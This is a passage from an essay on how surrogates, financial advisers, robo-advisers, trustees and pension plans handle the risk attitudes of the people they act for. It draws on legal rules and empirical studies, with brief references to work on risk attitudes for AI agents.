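Under the Illinois Act, if the patient's wishes remain unknown after reasonable efforts to discover them, the surrogate decides according to the patient's best interests. Buchak's Risk Principle also provides a default for when the person's attitude to risk is unknown, which is to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude, but the Act has no rule about how cautious the surrogate should be.

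In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* makes best interests the standard from the start. The decision-maker must consider the patient's past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote down while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her. He must also consult carers and others where practicable and appropriate. The Act does not define "best interests" because, according to its explanatory notes, it covers such a wide range of decisions. Even someone the patient appointed under a lasting power of attorney must act in her best interests.

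Suppose the cautious patient from the first example is unconscious, and her daughter knows that her mother would rather lose two years for certain than risk losing eighteen. Substituted judgement clearly favours Treatment 1. Under the English best-interests standard, the patient's caution is strong evidence for Treatment 1, but a decision-maker who had considered her caution could still choose Treatment 2 if he reasonably believed that treatment was better for her. The best-interests standard therefore allows the required and permissive rules, but the decision-maker must consider which treatment he would choose under deference.

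The standards also differ on Makins's reluctant patient. If she was always cautious and wished she weren't, "what the patient would have done" most naturally means the cautious choice. Her desire to be bolder might count as something she "intended", but that would stretch the word. An English decision-maker can treat the desire as one of her wishes and give it whatever weight seems right. Neither statute contains Makins's rule that the attitude the patient endorses should prevail.

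### How accurately relatives choose

Substituted judgement works only if relatives know what the patient would choose. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler published a systematic review of 16 studies that tested this with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Typically, patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations and surrogates predicted their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment preferences with them.

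Random guessing would be right half the time in a yes-or-no choice, so 68% accuracy is modest. The figure also measures how well people predict patients' treatment choices, not their attitudes to risk. A son who wrongly predicts that his father would refuse an operation may have misjudged how cautious his father is, how much disability would bother him, or what he believes about his chances.

How much accuracy a relative needs depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the daughter isn't sure whether her mother is risk-neutral or cautious, with the risk function r(p) = p². If her mother is cautious, Treatment 2 is as bad for her as a certain loss of 3.42 years, while Treatment 1 loses her 2, so wrongly picking Treatment 2 is as bad as losing 1.42 years. If her mother is risk-neutral, wrongly picking Treatment 1 is only as bad as losing 0.2 years. If the daughter goes by the average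 loss, she should pick Treatment 2 only if she is at least 88% sure that her mother is risk-neutral. But if her mother is either cautious or bold, with r(p) = √p for bold, wrongly picking Treatment 1 is as bad as losing about 1.08 years, and the daughter need only be 57% sure that her mother is bold. A daughter who was 68% sure that her mother wasn't cautious should therefore pick Treatment 1 in the first case and Treatment 2 in the second.

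### Whether people choose for others as they choose for themselves

Deference can also fail because people who choose for others don't act on what they know. French general practitioners say they are less willing to take risks with their patients' health than with their own. Nebout, Cavillon and Ventelou (2018), in *Comparing GPs’ risk attitudes for their own health and for their patients’*, surveyed 1,568 of them by telephone and asked them to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The average was 5.13 for their own health and 3.31 for their patients'.

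Nebout and colleagues doubt that fear of being sued explains the gap, because such lawsuits are extremely rare in France. They also doubt that the doctors were trying to look responsible, because half of them answered the question about patients first and the order made no difference. The doctors may be paternalistic, or they may know that they are more willing than most people to take risks with their own health, perhaps because they can be sure of good care if something goes wrong, and so choose more cautiously for patients. Only a comparison with patients' own attitudes could settle this. Still, doctors who were willing to take more risks with their own health tended to accept more for their patients too, which would be surprising if they were following what each patient wanted.

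The GPs' caution fits a meta-analysis by the psychologist Pavel Atanasov, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people*. He combined 28 effects from 18 studies with 4,784 participants and found that people were slightly more cautious for others than for themselves, by 0.15 standard deviations. The difference was 0.33 when the choice involved possible losses and disappeared when people could only gain. It was also 0.33 when the chooser and recipient had a reciprocal relationship and 0.11 when they didn't, but that gap could easily be due to chance. Atanasov suggests that people try to avoid blame for losses more than they seek credit for gains. If so, relatives choosing a treatment are likely to be too cautious, since they often face possible losses and may have to explain themselves to the rest of the family.

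Other evidence is less consistent. Polman and Wu's meta-analysis found mixed results, and Demnitz (2020), in *Risky Choices on Behalf of Others*, lists eight results from experiments in which people could both win and lose money. People were less cautious for others than for themselves in three, equally cautious in three and more cautious in two. The experiments used different tasks and ways of paying the chooser, but Demnitz found conflicting results even among those that used the same kind of task or payment.

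His own experiments also count against the idea that fear of blame makes people cautious. In one, participants with a virtual budget decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost, either for themselves or for another participant, and some had to justify their decisions. Those choosing for a stranger were less cautious than those choosing for themselves, and having to justify their choices made them less cautious still. A similar experiment about planting crops showed no such effect of choosing for another person.

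Some of the disagreement may come from different ideas of what counts as caution. Nebout and colleagues cite research in which American doctors recommended some treatments to patients more often than they chose them for themselves. These treatments offered a better chance of survival but caused more complications. The doctors' advice therefore reduced the risk of death but raised the risk of complications, so a single measure of risk-taking could classify it as either cautious or risky.

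Polman and Wu's finding is more troubling for deference: people's choices for others have little to do with their predictions of what those others would choose. A daughter might correctly predict that her mother would choose the risky treatment, yet choose the safe one because she couldn't face having caused the worse result. Better information about her mother's attitude to risk would not change that choice.

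A patient can reduce the problem by recording her decisions while she still can. In Illinois, a valid living will that covers her condition takes effect according to its terms, so no relative has to work out her attitude to risk. In England and Wales, whoever decides for her must at least consider her written statement, and she can use an advance decision to refuse a treatment outright. These documents are mandates, and they work best for treatments she could foresee. If she wrote only that she would refuse a ventilator, her daughter would still have to guess whether she would accept a 10% chance of losing eighteen years.

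## Financial advisers: client profiles, suitable advice and disclosure

Unlike the daughter at the hospital, a financial adviser can ask the person he is acting for. In the United States and the European Union, the law requires him to ask the client about her aims, means and tolerance for risk before he recommends an investment.

The older American rule comes from FINRA, the private body that supervises the country's stockbrokers. *2111. Suitability* requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer's "investment profile". The profile includes her age, other investments, financial situation, tax status, aims, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. The broker must also understand the product well enough to know that it suits at least some investors. He may not recommend a series of trades that is excessive for her,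 even if each trade would be suitable alone.

In June 2020 FINRA amended the rule so that it no longer applies to recommendations under Regulation Best Interest. This stricter standard, set by the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), covers brokers' recommendations to retail customers. The broker must act in the customer's best interest, without putting his own interest first, and he still works from a profile that includes her risk tolerance. American law treats investment advisers separately, as fiduciaries. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation of their duties of care and loyalty, they must find out about a retail client's finances, experience and goals and give advice in her best interest.

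Article 25(2) of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, requires firms to ask about a client's financial situation, "including his ability to bear losses", and his objectives, "including his risk tolerance" (text reproduced by Better Regulation). An adviser could confuse these two things. Ability to bear losses is risk capacity, while risk tolerance is close to what decision theorists call a risk attitude.

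These texts regulate how well the advice fits the client, not the adviser's own attitude to risk, so a cautious adviser and a bold one have the same duties. In Thoma's terms, the law is roughly deferential about how much risk is suitable for a client, but permissive about which of the suitable investments the adviser picks.

In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a directive that would have kept the EU's suitability tests but made them lighter. According to Agence Europe, advisers who offered diversified, simple and low-cost products would no longer have had to assess a client's knowledge and experience. The negotiators also dropped a separate "best interests" test that the European Commission had proposed. On 12 November 2026 the Parliament unexpectedly rejected the directive by 300 votes to 286, as the law firm Arthur Cox reports in *EU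 Retail Investment Strategy* (2026). El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo rechaza la directiva de la estrategia de inversión minorista* (2026) describes renegotiation as the most likely next step. The existing suitability rules still apply.

### From questionnaire to review

The adviser starts by collecting facts about the client. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, sets out how in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023). For investments that are risky or hard to sell, he may need to know the client's income and its source, savings, property, debts and regular financial commitments. He should also find out whether she expects a large expense, such as a house or a child's education, and how long she can leave the money invested.

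ESMA is wary of letting clients assess themselves. It advises firms to ask a client how large a loss she would accept over a given period, or how she would react if her portfolio fell by a specific amount, rather than whether she feels comfortable with risk. Firms should also use practical examples to test her understanding of diversification, because people may say they understand it when they don't.

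Next, the firm turns the client's answers into a profile, which determines the kinds of product that are generally suitable for her. The adviser recommends a product that fits the profile and discloses the costs and his conflicts of interest, such as a commission from the fund he recommends.

If the relationship continues, the firm has to keep the profile up to date. Retirement might trigger a review, and ESMA suggests that clients with riskier profiles may need more frequent ones. ESMA also describes how an adviser who wants to sell an unsuitable product can abuse the process by encouraging the client to "update" her answers until the product fits. Its example of good practice is to check for profiles that change too often or just before a purchase, and refer them to the firm's control staff.

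### A client who wants more risk than she can bear

Suppose a 63-year-old client has $200,000 in savings and will retire in two years. She will need $160,000 then to pay off her mortgage, so she can afford to lose $40,000, or 20%. But when her adviser asks what loss she would accept, she says 40%. He assumes that a stock fund could lose half its value before she retires and that cash would lose nothing.

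Her stated tolerance would allow her to keep 80% of her savings in stocks, since she would lose 40% of her savings if the fund halved. Her capacity allows only 40% in stocks. If the fund did halve, putting 80% in stocks would leave her with $120,000, which is $40,000 less than she owes.

FINRA prohibits a broker from recommending an investment unless he has a reasonable basis to believe the customer has the financial ability to meet the commitment. ESMA tells firms to contact a client whose answers contradict each other, and the conversation may resolve the contradiction. If the client would be happy to work for three more years or move to a smaller house, she can bear larger losses than her answers indicated. If not, the adviser should recommend no more than 40% in stocks, however willing she is to take risks.

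Suppose that her sister has $200,000 that she will never need, but would accept a loss of only 10%. She could afford to put it all in stocks, but her tolerance for loss limits stocks to 20%. Neither FINRA's rule nor the EU directive gives a formula for combining tolerance and capacity, but an adviser who has to respect both limits will usually apply the lower one. A client's attitude to risk can therefore reduce the recommended risk below what the client can afford, but can't raise it above that.

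This looks like Buchak's Risk Principle, but she defaults to caution only when the person's attitude to risk is unknown. The adviser knows the first sister is bold and must still limit her risk, because she has told him she needs the money for her mortgage.

FINRA's rule covers recommendations, so the client can still buy the stock fund on her own initiative. Similarly, a patient in England can make a decision that her doctor thinks unwise, but she can't require the doctor to recommend it.

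### What the client can agree to

The cautious client whose adviser put $10,000 into a start-up could afford to lose the money, so her capacity for loss was not the problem. If she had signed an agreement accepting his bolder attitude to risk, philosophers might disagree about whether she had a complaint, but the agreement would not release him from the suitability rules. FINRA says that brokers cannot disclaim their responsibilities. ESMA treats any agreement intended to limit a firm's responsibility for the suitability assessment as a breach of the rules, and tells firms not to make clients confirm that a product is suitable.

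The SEC's interpretation gives an adviser and client more room to shape their relationship by contract. The adviser must disclose the material facts and the client must give informed consent, but she can't waive his fiduciary duty altogether. For example, she could hire him to manage one small speculative account and leave the rest of her savings with someone else, but he would still have to consider whether the account was in her interest.

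Large institutions can take on more of the responsibility. A broker advising an institution meets FINRA's duty to fit the advice to the customer if the broker reasonably believes that the institution can evaluate investment risks itself, and the institution confirms that it is using its own judgement. In the EU, a firm may assume that a professional client has the necessary knowledge and experience. These exceptions let disclosure and agreement replace some of the profiling, but only for clients who are likely to understand what they are agreeing to.

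FINRA also exempts general models that show how to divide savings between stocks, bonds and cash. The firm must base the model on accepted investment theory, disclose its important assumptions and avoid recommending particular securities. A customer who uses such a model decides for herself whether it suits her.

### What risk questionnaires measure

Asking a client for the largest loss she would accept helps an adviser set a limit, but the adviser learns little about her risk function. Suppose two clients both answer 10% on the questionnaire, and a fund has a 40% chance of gaining 30% and a 60% chance of losing 10%. The fund is within both clients' limits and gains 6% on average. If each percentage point matters equally to both of them, a risk-neutral client would prefer the fund to cash. A client with r(p) = p² would value the fund at −10 + 0.16 × 40 = −3.6%, so she would prefer cash.

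The answer also mixes the client's attitude to risk with her means and her beliefs about the odds. An adviser can separate some of these by asking about her finances and checking that she understands the odds, but a short form that totals her answers into a score may not separate them.

The risk-profiling tools that firms use have often been poor. The UK regulator reviewed 11 of them for its 2011 guidance and found that nine had weaknesses that could lead to flawed results. That review is old, and it covered the design of the tools rather than how clients' investments turned out.

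In a study published in 2017, the psychologist Renato Frey and colleagues compared 39 measures of risk attitudes in 1,507 adults. People's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks were fairly consistent across measures, and they stayed stable when some participants repeated the measures six months later. Their choices in experimental tasks, such as picking between gambles, were much less consistent. Clatterbuck and colleagues, who discuss how to measure risk attitudes for AI agents, warn that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones.

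This is awkward for ESMA, which discourages clients from rating their own tolerance and suggests asking what they would choose in uncertain situations. But a stable answer isn't necessarily the one an adviser needs. Someone may consistently call herself a risk-taker because she rides a motorcycle, yet be cautious with her pension. A question about a specific loss to her savings at least concerns her attitude to financial risk.

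### How much the adviser matters

In *Retail Financial Advice* (2017), Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues tested whether clients' profiles determine their investments, using records from four Canadian financial firms that covered more than 10,000 advisers and their 800,000 clients. They compared the share of each client's portfolio in stocks with the firm's information about the client, including risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, income, occupation and financial knowledge.

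Clients whose answers showed the least risk tolerance had, on average, about 40% of their portfolios in stocks, and those whose answers showed the most had about 80%. But clients' recorded characteristics together explained only 12% of the variation in this share. Adding the adviser's identity increased this to 30%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed the share in stocks by 20 percentage points, half the difference between the least and most risk-tolerant clients.

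There is good evidence that advisers cause at least part of the difference, although bold clients may also look for bold advisers. The researchers followed clients who had to change advisers because the old one died, retired or resigned. These clients had not gone looking for someone different, but their portfolios still moved away from what the old adviser's clients typically held and towards what the new adviser's clients held.

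An earlier version, *Retail Financial Advice* (2014), reports that the recorded characteristics and the adviser's identity together explained 35% of the variation in the share of this group's new investments that went into stocks. When the researchers replaced the recorded characteristics with a separate term for each client, which captures anything about the client that stays the same, the figure rose to 47.5%. Clients therefore seem to differ in lasting ways that the forms don't record. Some of these differences may be in their attitudes to risk, though the term would also capture a house, an inheritance or a lasting dislike of banks.

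Many advisers had accounts at their own firms, so the researchers could also compare what advisers bought for themselves with what they recommended. For every 10 percentage points more that an adviser held in stocks, the adviser's clients held about 2.5 points more, after the researchers accounted for the clients' characteristics and the adviser's age and gender. Advisers aged 60 or over put about 10 percentage points more of their clients' portfolios into stocks than the youngest advisers did. Foerster and colleagues suggest that older advisers may worry less about their reputations or respond more to the higher commissions on stock funds.

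This doesn't prove that the advisers broke the rules. About half of the clients in the main sample described their tolerance as "moderate", and a portfolio with 55% in stocks might suit such a client as well as one with 75%. A suitability rule can exclude investments that are clearly wrong for a client and still leave most of the choice to the adviser. But if two clients with the same profile can end up with allocations to stocks 20 percentage points apart because they have different advisers, the profile affects the portfolio much less than a deferential rule would require.

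The clients' final say also made little difference. The Canadian advisers recommended investments and carried out trades, but they were not allowed to trade without a client's approval. Clients could refuse a recommendation, but many probably relied on the adviser who made it to help them judge it. Nearly half of the clients reported low financial knowledge.

Advisers may also lead people to take more risk overall. From 2001, a rule change made it harder to work as an adviser in Canada outside Quebec, which reduced the share of households there using an adviser by about 4 percentage points. Based on a comparison with Quebec households, the 2014 version estimates that having an adviser raises the share of financial assets in stocks by 30 percentage points. The estimate applies to households whose use of an adviser depended on the rule change, so it may not hold for others.

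A timid client who wants a bolder adviser may welcome this effect, but she would pay considerable fees for it. If stocks return 6 percentage points a year more than safe assets, holding 30 percentage points more in stocks would earn her an extra 1.8% a year on average. The extra fees, compared with funds that automatically move savers from stocks to bonds as they approach retirement, are 1.7% a year in the 2014 version and 1.5% in the published version. After fees, she would be taking much more risk for almost no extra return.

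### Advisers who follow their own advice

In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero found that many advisers invest their own money in the same expensive way they advise their clients to, so commissions may not be the only reason for expensive advice. Their data covered more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients at two Canadian firms between 1999 and 2013, and included the personal trades of most of the advisers.

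Advisers and clients both traded often, bought funds that had recently done well and preferred expensive funds whose managers try to beat the market. Funds charged an average of 2.44% a year in advisers' own portfolios and 2.35% in clients' portfolios. After fees, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than comparable passive investments. Advisers who encouraged their clients to chase past returns usually chased them too, although the correlations between advisers' and clients' trading habits were modest, from 0.12 to 0.31.

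The advisers continued to invest in much the same way after they had left the industry and no longer had clients to persuade. This suggests that they hadn't bought expensive funds just so that they could tell clients they owned them. Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that many of the advisers sincerely believed in bad investments. In a 2018 version of the paper, they caution that other advisers may well respond to commissions and that the results may not apply to other firms or countries.

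The study is about beliefs more than attitudes to risk. An adviser who expects stocks to do very well and one who tolerates more risk may recommend the same portfolio, and Foerster and colleagues can't distinguish the two by how much a client holds in stocks. Better evidence might change the optimist's recommendations, but the risk-tolerant adviser would have to set his own attitude aside and apply the client's.

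Some common safeguards would not protect clients from the adviser's optimism or his boldness. A ban on commissions removes a reason to recommend bad funds, but it leaves both traits unchanged. Making him invest in what he recommends would change little, because he already does. If a client asked to see his portfolio, she would find the same funds he had recommended to her and might trust him more.

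### Disclosing a conflict and disclosing a risk

An adviser can disclose that he earns a commission on a fund, so that the client knows why his advice might be biased. He can also disclose that the fund could lose half its value, which she can compare with the loss she is able and willing to bear. Most of the experimental evidence against disclosure is about conflicts of interest, such as the commission, and not about investment risk.

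Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published the best-known experiment in 2005. Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other participants examined the jar more closely and advised them. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate. Others earned more if it was high, which gave them a conflict of interest, and half of the guessers they advised were told about it.

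Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The guessers discounted the advice when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough. Average guesses in the three groups were about $14, $17 and $18. Disclosure therefore left the guessers with less accurate guesses and less money, while their advisers earned more.

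Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or may have felt less guilty about giving biased advice once the other person had been warned. It was hard for the guessers to correct for the bias because they knew its direction but could not know its size.

In 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted his advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would suggest that they thought he was dishonest. They felt less pressure if someone else disclosed the conflict or if they could decide in private. In other experiments, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. Disclosure may therefore work better by discouraging advisers from accepting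 conflicts than by helping clients correct for biased advice.

These were short encounters between strangers, whereas a real adviser has a reputation and a regulator to worry about. But real clients have more trouble judging the advice, since they may not find out for years whether a fund was a bad choice.

Disclosing a level of risk requires less of the client, as long as she understands it. For many retail investments, the EU requires a short document that rates the product's risk from 1 to 7 and shows how it might perform in different scenarios. When the Parliament rejected the wider directive in November 2026, it approved a separate reform of these documents by 311 votes to 261. Arthur Cox says the reform would add a "Product at a Glance" dashboard and let readers open further layers of detail online.

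More disclosure can also leave clients less informed. According to cash.ch's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger*, René Repasi, who leads the German Social Democrats in the Parliament, defended the rejection of the directive by saying that it would have overloaded consumers with extra information about costs and products. His complaint was about a political compromise and does not show what consumers would have understood.

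Tests of American disclosure documents give some support to the concern. The SEC requires brokers and advisers to give retail clients Form CRS, a short summary of their services, fees and conflicts of interest. When the RAND Corporation tested a draft in 2018, most people surveyed said it would help them, but interviews showed that some people misunderstood important parts, including the firm's legal duties to them. In another experiment, the economist John Beshears and colleagues gave university employees a short summary of mutual funds in place of the full legal document. The summary saved them time but hardly changed what they chose.

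A conflict statement covers the adviser's pay and a risk rating covers the product, so the client doesn't learn from either how bold her adviser is. The Canadian records suggest a third kind of disclosure that would be more useful here. A firm could tell a new client, for example, that her adviser's clients usually hold 75% in stocks, while similar clients of its other advisers hold 55%. She would then know something about his habits before she hired him and could ask for a different adviser. She would still need a rough idea of how much she could lose with each portfolio, and the experiments on conflicts don't show whether clients would use the information well.

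### Automated advisers

Robo-advisers automate this procedure. The client answers questions online, and the software assigns her a profile, recommends a portfolio and often manages it for her. In the EU, robo-advisers must follow the same suitability rules as human advisers.

The software removes one problem that Foerster and colleagues found, since two clients of the same service who give identical answers should get the same portfolio, however bold or cautious a human adviser might have been. But someone at the firm still has to decide how much stock goes with each set of answers. If that person chooses high shares of stock, all of the service's clients could end up in riskier portfolios than they want, whereas a bold human adviser affects only the few dozen or few hundred people he advises.

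Automated advice also relies more heavily on the questionnaire. A human adviser might notice that a client hesitates over a question or keeps mentioning her mortgage. ESMA therefore expects automated services to flag inconsistent answers, explain difficult questions and consider making a person available to help. They must also tell clients how far humans are involved and whether the answers are the only basis for the advice. ESMA thinks clients may be more likely to overestimate their own knowledge when no human is there to question them.

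Asking clients more questions helps only if the software uses the answers. In a 2018 study comparing automated advisers, Michael Tertilt and Peter Scholz found that some of the questions had no effect on the client's risk category. A client who saw a long questionnaire could easily have overestimated how much the advice reflected her answers.

An automated adviser can also have a conflict of interest that affects how much risk it takes. In 2022 the brokerage Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to settle an SEC case about its automated service, without admitting or denying the findings. The service charged no advisory fee but kept part of each client's portfolio in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a profit. According to the SEC, Schwab had told clients that the amount of cash came from a disciplined method of building portfolios, although its own analysis showed that under most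 market conditions the cash would leave them with less money. A cautious client might have been glad to hold the cash, but clients could not tell from their holdings that Schwab had set the amount partly for its own benefit.

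## Trustees and workplace pensions: a common standard and a limited menu

Financial advisers must ask each client about her tolerance for risk, even if her answers affect the portfolio less than they should. Trustees and employers who run pension plans usually don't ask. A trustee follows a legal standard that depends on the trust's purpose and the beneficiaries' circumstances. Many American employers select a menu of funds and let each employee choose from it.

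A trust begins when one person, the settlor, hands over property to a trustee, who manages it for one or more beneficiaries. Settlors often create trusts in their wills, so the settlor may be dead by the time the trustee invests the money. Some beneficiaries may be small children or not yet born. The trustee therefore cannot match everyone's attitude to risk.

### From safe lists to the prudent investor

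When John McLean of Boston died in 1823, he left $50,000 in trust. The trustees were to invest it at their discretion and pay the income to his widow. After her death, Harvard College and the Massachusetts General Hospital would each receive half of the capital. The trustees bought shares in manufacturing and insurance companies, some of the money was lost, and the college and the hospital sued the surviving trustee. In *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830), the state's highest court ruled in his favour. The court said that no investment was perfectly safe, and held that a trustee should invest as prudent people do when they want their own money to last, considering both the income and the safety of the capital.

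*The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2017) explains that few courts at the time gave trustees so much freedom. After the speculative boom in South Sea Company shares collapsed in 1720, English judges settled on a short list of proper investments, mainly government bonds and first mortgages. American states had similar lists, and most kept them until the mid-twentieth century. Even the states that adopted the "prudent man" standard from *Amory* gradually turned it into a set of prohibitions. In 1959 the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, still treated shares in companies without regular earnings and dividends as presumptively improper.

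These rules were close to Buchak's default of choosing cautiously for people whose attitudes are unknown. But they guarded against only some risks. Bonds protected beneficiaries from company bankruptcies but exposed them to inflation. Courts also judged each investment separately, so a trustee who bought twenty different shares could be criticised for any one that did badly. They often judged with hindsight too. In 1931 a New Jersey court criticised executors for keeping the shares left by a man who had died in August 1929, on the grounds that everyone had known a crash was coming.

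The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a 1994 model law, replaced this approach, and by 2006 every state had adopted it or something similar. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995) reproduces its text and the official comments. Under the Uniform Act, no type of investment is automatically improper. Trustees must consider the portfolio as a whole, and they must diversify it unless special circumstances, such as a wish to keep a family business, make that unwise. Courts must judge a decision by what the trustee could have known when making it.

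### Why the whole portfolio matters

Suppose a share has an even chance of gaining 30% or losing 10% over the next year. A trustee who puts all the money into it has a 50% chance of a loss. If he puts half into a second, independent share with the same odds, the average gain is still 10% but the chance of a loss falls to 25%. For a beneficiary with r(p) = p², the single share is worth no more than cash, while the pair is worth a certain gain of 2.5%. A risk-neutral beneficiary values both at 10%. Only a risk-seeking beneficiary would object, and with r(p) = √p the value to her falls only slightly, from about 18.3% to 17.3%.

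Trustees can therefore diversify without knowing how cautious a beneficiary is. The comments to the Act describe the risk that diversification removes as uncompensated, because investors can't expect a higher return for owning too few stocks. During the oil embargo of 1973, for example, shares in international oil companies fell while shares in American oil and coal producers rose. A trustee who owned all of them would have lost less than one who owned only the international companies, even if each share looked risky by itself.

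A trustee's attitude to risk matters more when he decides how much to hold in stocks overall, because more stock usually means a higher average return and larger possible losses.

### What suits the trust

The Act requires a strategy with risk and return objectives "reasonably suited to the trust". The trustee must consider the trust's purposes and terms, the payments it has to make, the beneficiaries' other resources so far as he knows them, and their need for income or ready cash. For example, according to the comments, a trust that supports an elderly widow of modest means can tolerate less risk than one that accumulates money for a rich young heir.

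In this example, "tolerance" means risk capacity, or how much the trust can lose and still make its payments. After losing a third of its value, a trust that must pay a widow $30,000 a year has enough left for 33 years of payments if it started with $1.5 million, but for less than seven years if it started with $300,000, ignoring any later gains or losses. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff note that trustees must assess risk tolerance from objective facts about the trust. The settlor's intentions when creating the trust take priority over the beneficiaries' later preferences.

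The required rule is the closest match of Thoma's three, since the trustee applies the same standard to a timid widow and a bold one. But the standard doesn't specify a percentage of stocks, and the current Restatement says that no general rule can fix a prudent degree of risk. Two trustees could reasonably choose 45% and 60% stocks for the same trust, and their own attitudes to risk might explain the difference. Banks and other professional trustees normally write an investment policy statement for each trust, with a target range for each type of asset. The statement works as a mandate, although the trustee writes it himself.

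Trustees can now also be liable for taking too little risk, so great caution is a poor default when they are unsure what beneficiaries want. For example, a trustee who holds only cash for a child who won't need the money for thirty years could fail her.

The effect on trusts is harder to measure. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff used banks' reports of their trust holdings to compare investments before and after each state's reform. Banks whose average trust was between the 25th and 90th percentiles in size bought more stock after the reforms, while banks with smaller trusts did not. We would expect this pattern if trustees considered how much loss a trust could bear. The trustees also seem to have rebalanced more often, selling some stock after prices rose to keep the trust from becoming riskier than planned.

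After the crash of 2008, some legal scholars argued that the reform had encouraged trustees to buy too much stock, and proposed a return to approved lists. These results are limited evidence against that view. The data are averages for each bank, so they can't show whether any particular trust held the right amount. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff do not claim that the new level of risk was the best one, and we can't tell from the size of a trust whether its beneficiaries were comfortable with the risk.

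### When beneficiaries differ

Ann McLean would have wanted a high income from her husband's trust, while Harvard and the hospital would have wanted the capital to grow. The 1994 Act requires trustees to act impartially between beneficiaries with different interests. Traditional accounting made this difficult, because interest and dividends went to the widow, and any rise in the price of the investments went to whoever received the capital.

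Suppose a $1 million trust could hold bonds that pay 5% interest a year and don't grow, or stocks that pay 2% a year in dividends and grow by an average of 6%. The bonds would give the widow $50,000 a year, and the stocks only $20,000. A trustee might buy bonds just to give her enough income, even if the trust could easily bear the risk of stocks. Almost every state now lets trustees count some growth as income or pay out a fixed percentage of the whole trust. With stocks and a 4% payout, the widow would get $40,000 in the first year and the capital would still grow by an average of $40,000. The trustee can then choose a level of risk for the trust as a whole and decide separately how to share the proceeds.

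These reforms deal more with conflicting interests than with conflicting attitudes to risk. If the widow is cautious and her son is bold, the Act has no formula for averaging the two. They could agree to let the trustee depart from the standard, but according to the comments in the Maine Legislature's bill, this works only if all the beneficiaries are legally capable and not misinformed. So one young grandchild with a share in the trust could prevent it.

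The settlor has much more power, because he can expand, restrict or eliminate the prudent investor rule in the terms of the trust. A trustee who reasonably relies on those terms is not liable to the beneficiaries. A settlor who is comfortable with risk could therefore have the trustee take risks that would alarm a beneficiary such as his widow, who would bear the losses even though she never agreed to the terms.

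### Section 404(c) and the pension menu

Savers in most American workplace pensions have more control than the beneficiaries of a trust. In a 401(k) plan, the most common type, an employee pays part of her wages into an account, and her employer often adds to it. Her retirement income depends on how the investments perform. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, or ERISA, holds the people who manage these plans to a standard of prudence much like a trustee's. Section 404(c) relieves them of responsibility for some losses if the saver controls her own account.

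Section 404(c) may originally have had a narrower purpose. In a 2026 letter to the Department of Labor about how employers select funds, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites someone who helped draft ERISA and recalled that the section was aimed mainly at small professional firms whose members wanted to make their own investment decisions without revealing them to one another. Those members had asked for control, whereas most employees who have it now got it by taking a job with a pension plan.

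A plan must meet several conditions to use section 404(c). First, the employer, or a committee acting for it, must put together a menu with a broad range of investments. According to Fidelity's *Compliance with ERISA Section 404(c)*, the menu must include at least three diversified options with materially different risks and returns, and a saver must be able to combine them to reach any level of risk that would normally be appropriate for her. She must also be able to move her money between them at least once every three months.

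Next, the plan has to give her enough information to choose. It must explain that the fiduciaries may not be liable for losses that directly and necessarily result from her instructions (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). It must also give her a chart showing each fund's costs and its returns over one, five and ten years alongside a market benchmark. Compliance with section 404(c) is optional for employers, so in 2010 the Department of Labor issued a separate rule that extended the basic disclosures to everyone who directs the investments in their own account.

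The saver then decides how to divide her money among the funds and when to change the mix. The employer doesn't have to advise her or ask about her attitude to risk. PLANSPONSOR's *Breaking Down ERISA Section 404(c) to the Basics* gives the example of an 80-year-old who puts everything into shares of small companies. A broker who had recommended this would have to show that it suited her. Under section 404(c), the employer is not liable for any loss if the menu was prudent and she chose the fund independently.

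The employer remains responsible for the menu. Suppose a saver puts $100,000 into a stock fund that charges 1% a year, when the employer could easily have offered an identical version for 0.2%. If the market falls by 30%, she bears the loss of about $30,000. But she may have a claim for the extra $800 a year in fees, because the employer failed to look for the cheaper version.

The Supreme Court has confirmed this division twice. In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), it held that fiduciaries have a continuing duty to monitor a plan's investments and remove imprudent ones. In 2022, in a case about Northwestern University's retirement plans, it rejected the argument that employees could not complain about bad funds if the plan also offered good ones. So a saver can be responsible for the risk of the fund she chooses, but her choice does not excuse the employer for offering a poor fund.

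### What savers can learn from three portfolios

Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether a similar menu would work for AI agents. They reproduce a simple example from Charles Schwab that compares three model portfolios using market returns from 1970 to 2014.

| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Bonds | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Cash | 20% | 10% | 5% |
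| Annual return | 8.1% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| Volatility (standard deviation) | 9.1% | 15.6% | 20.5% |
| Worst loss | 14.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |

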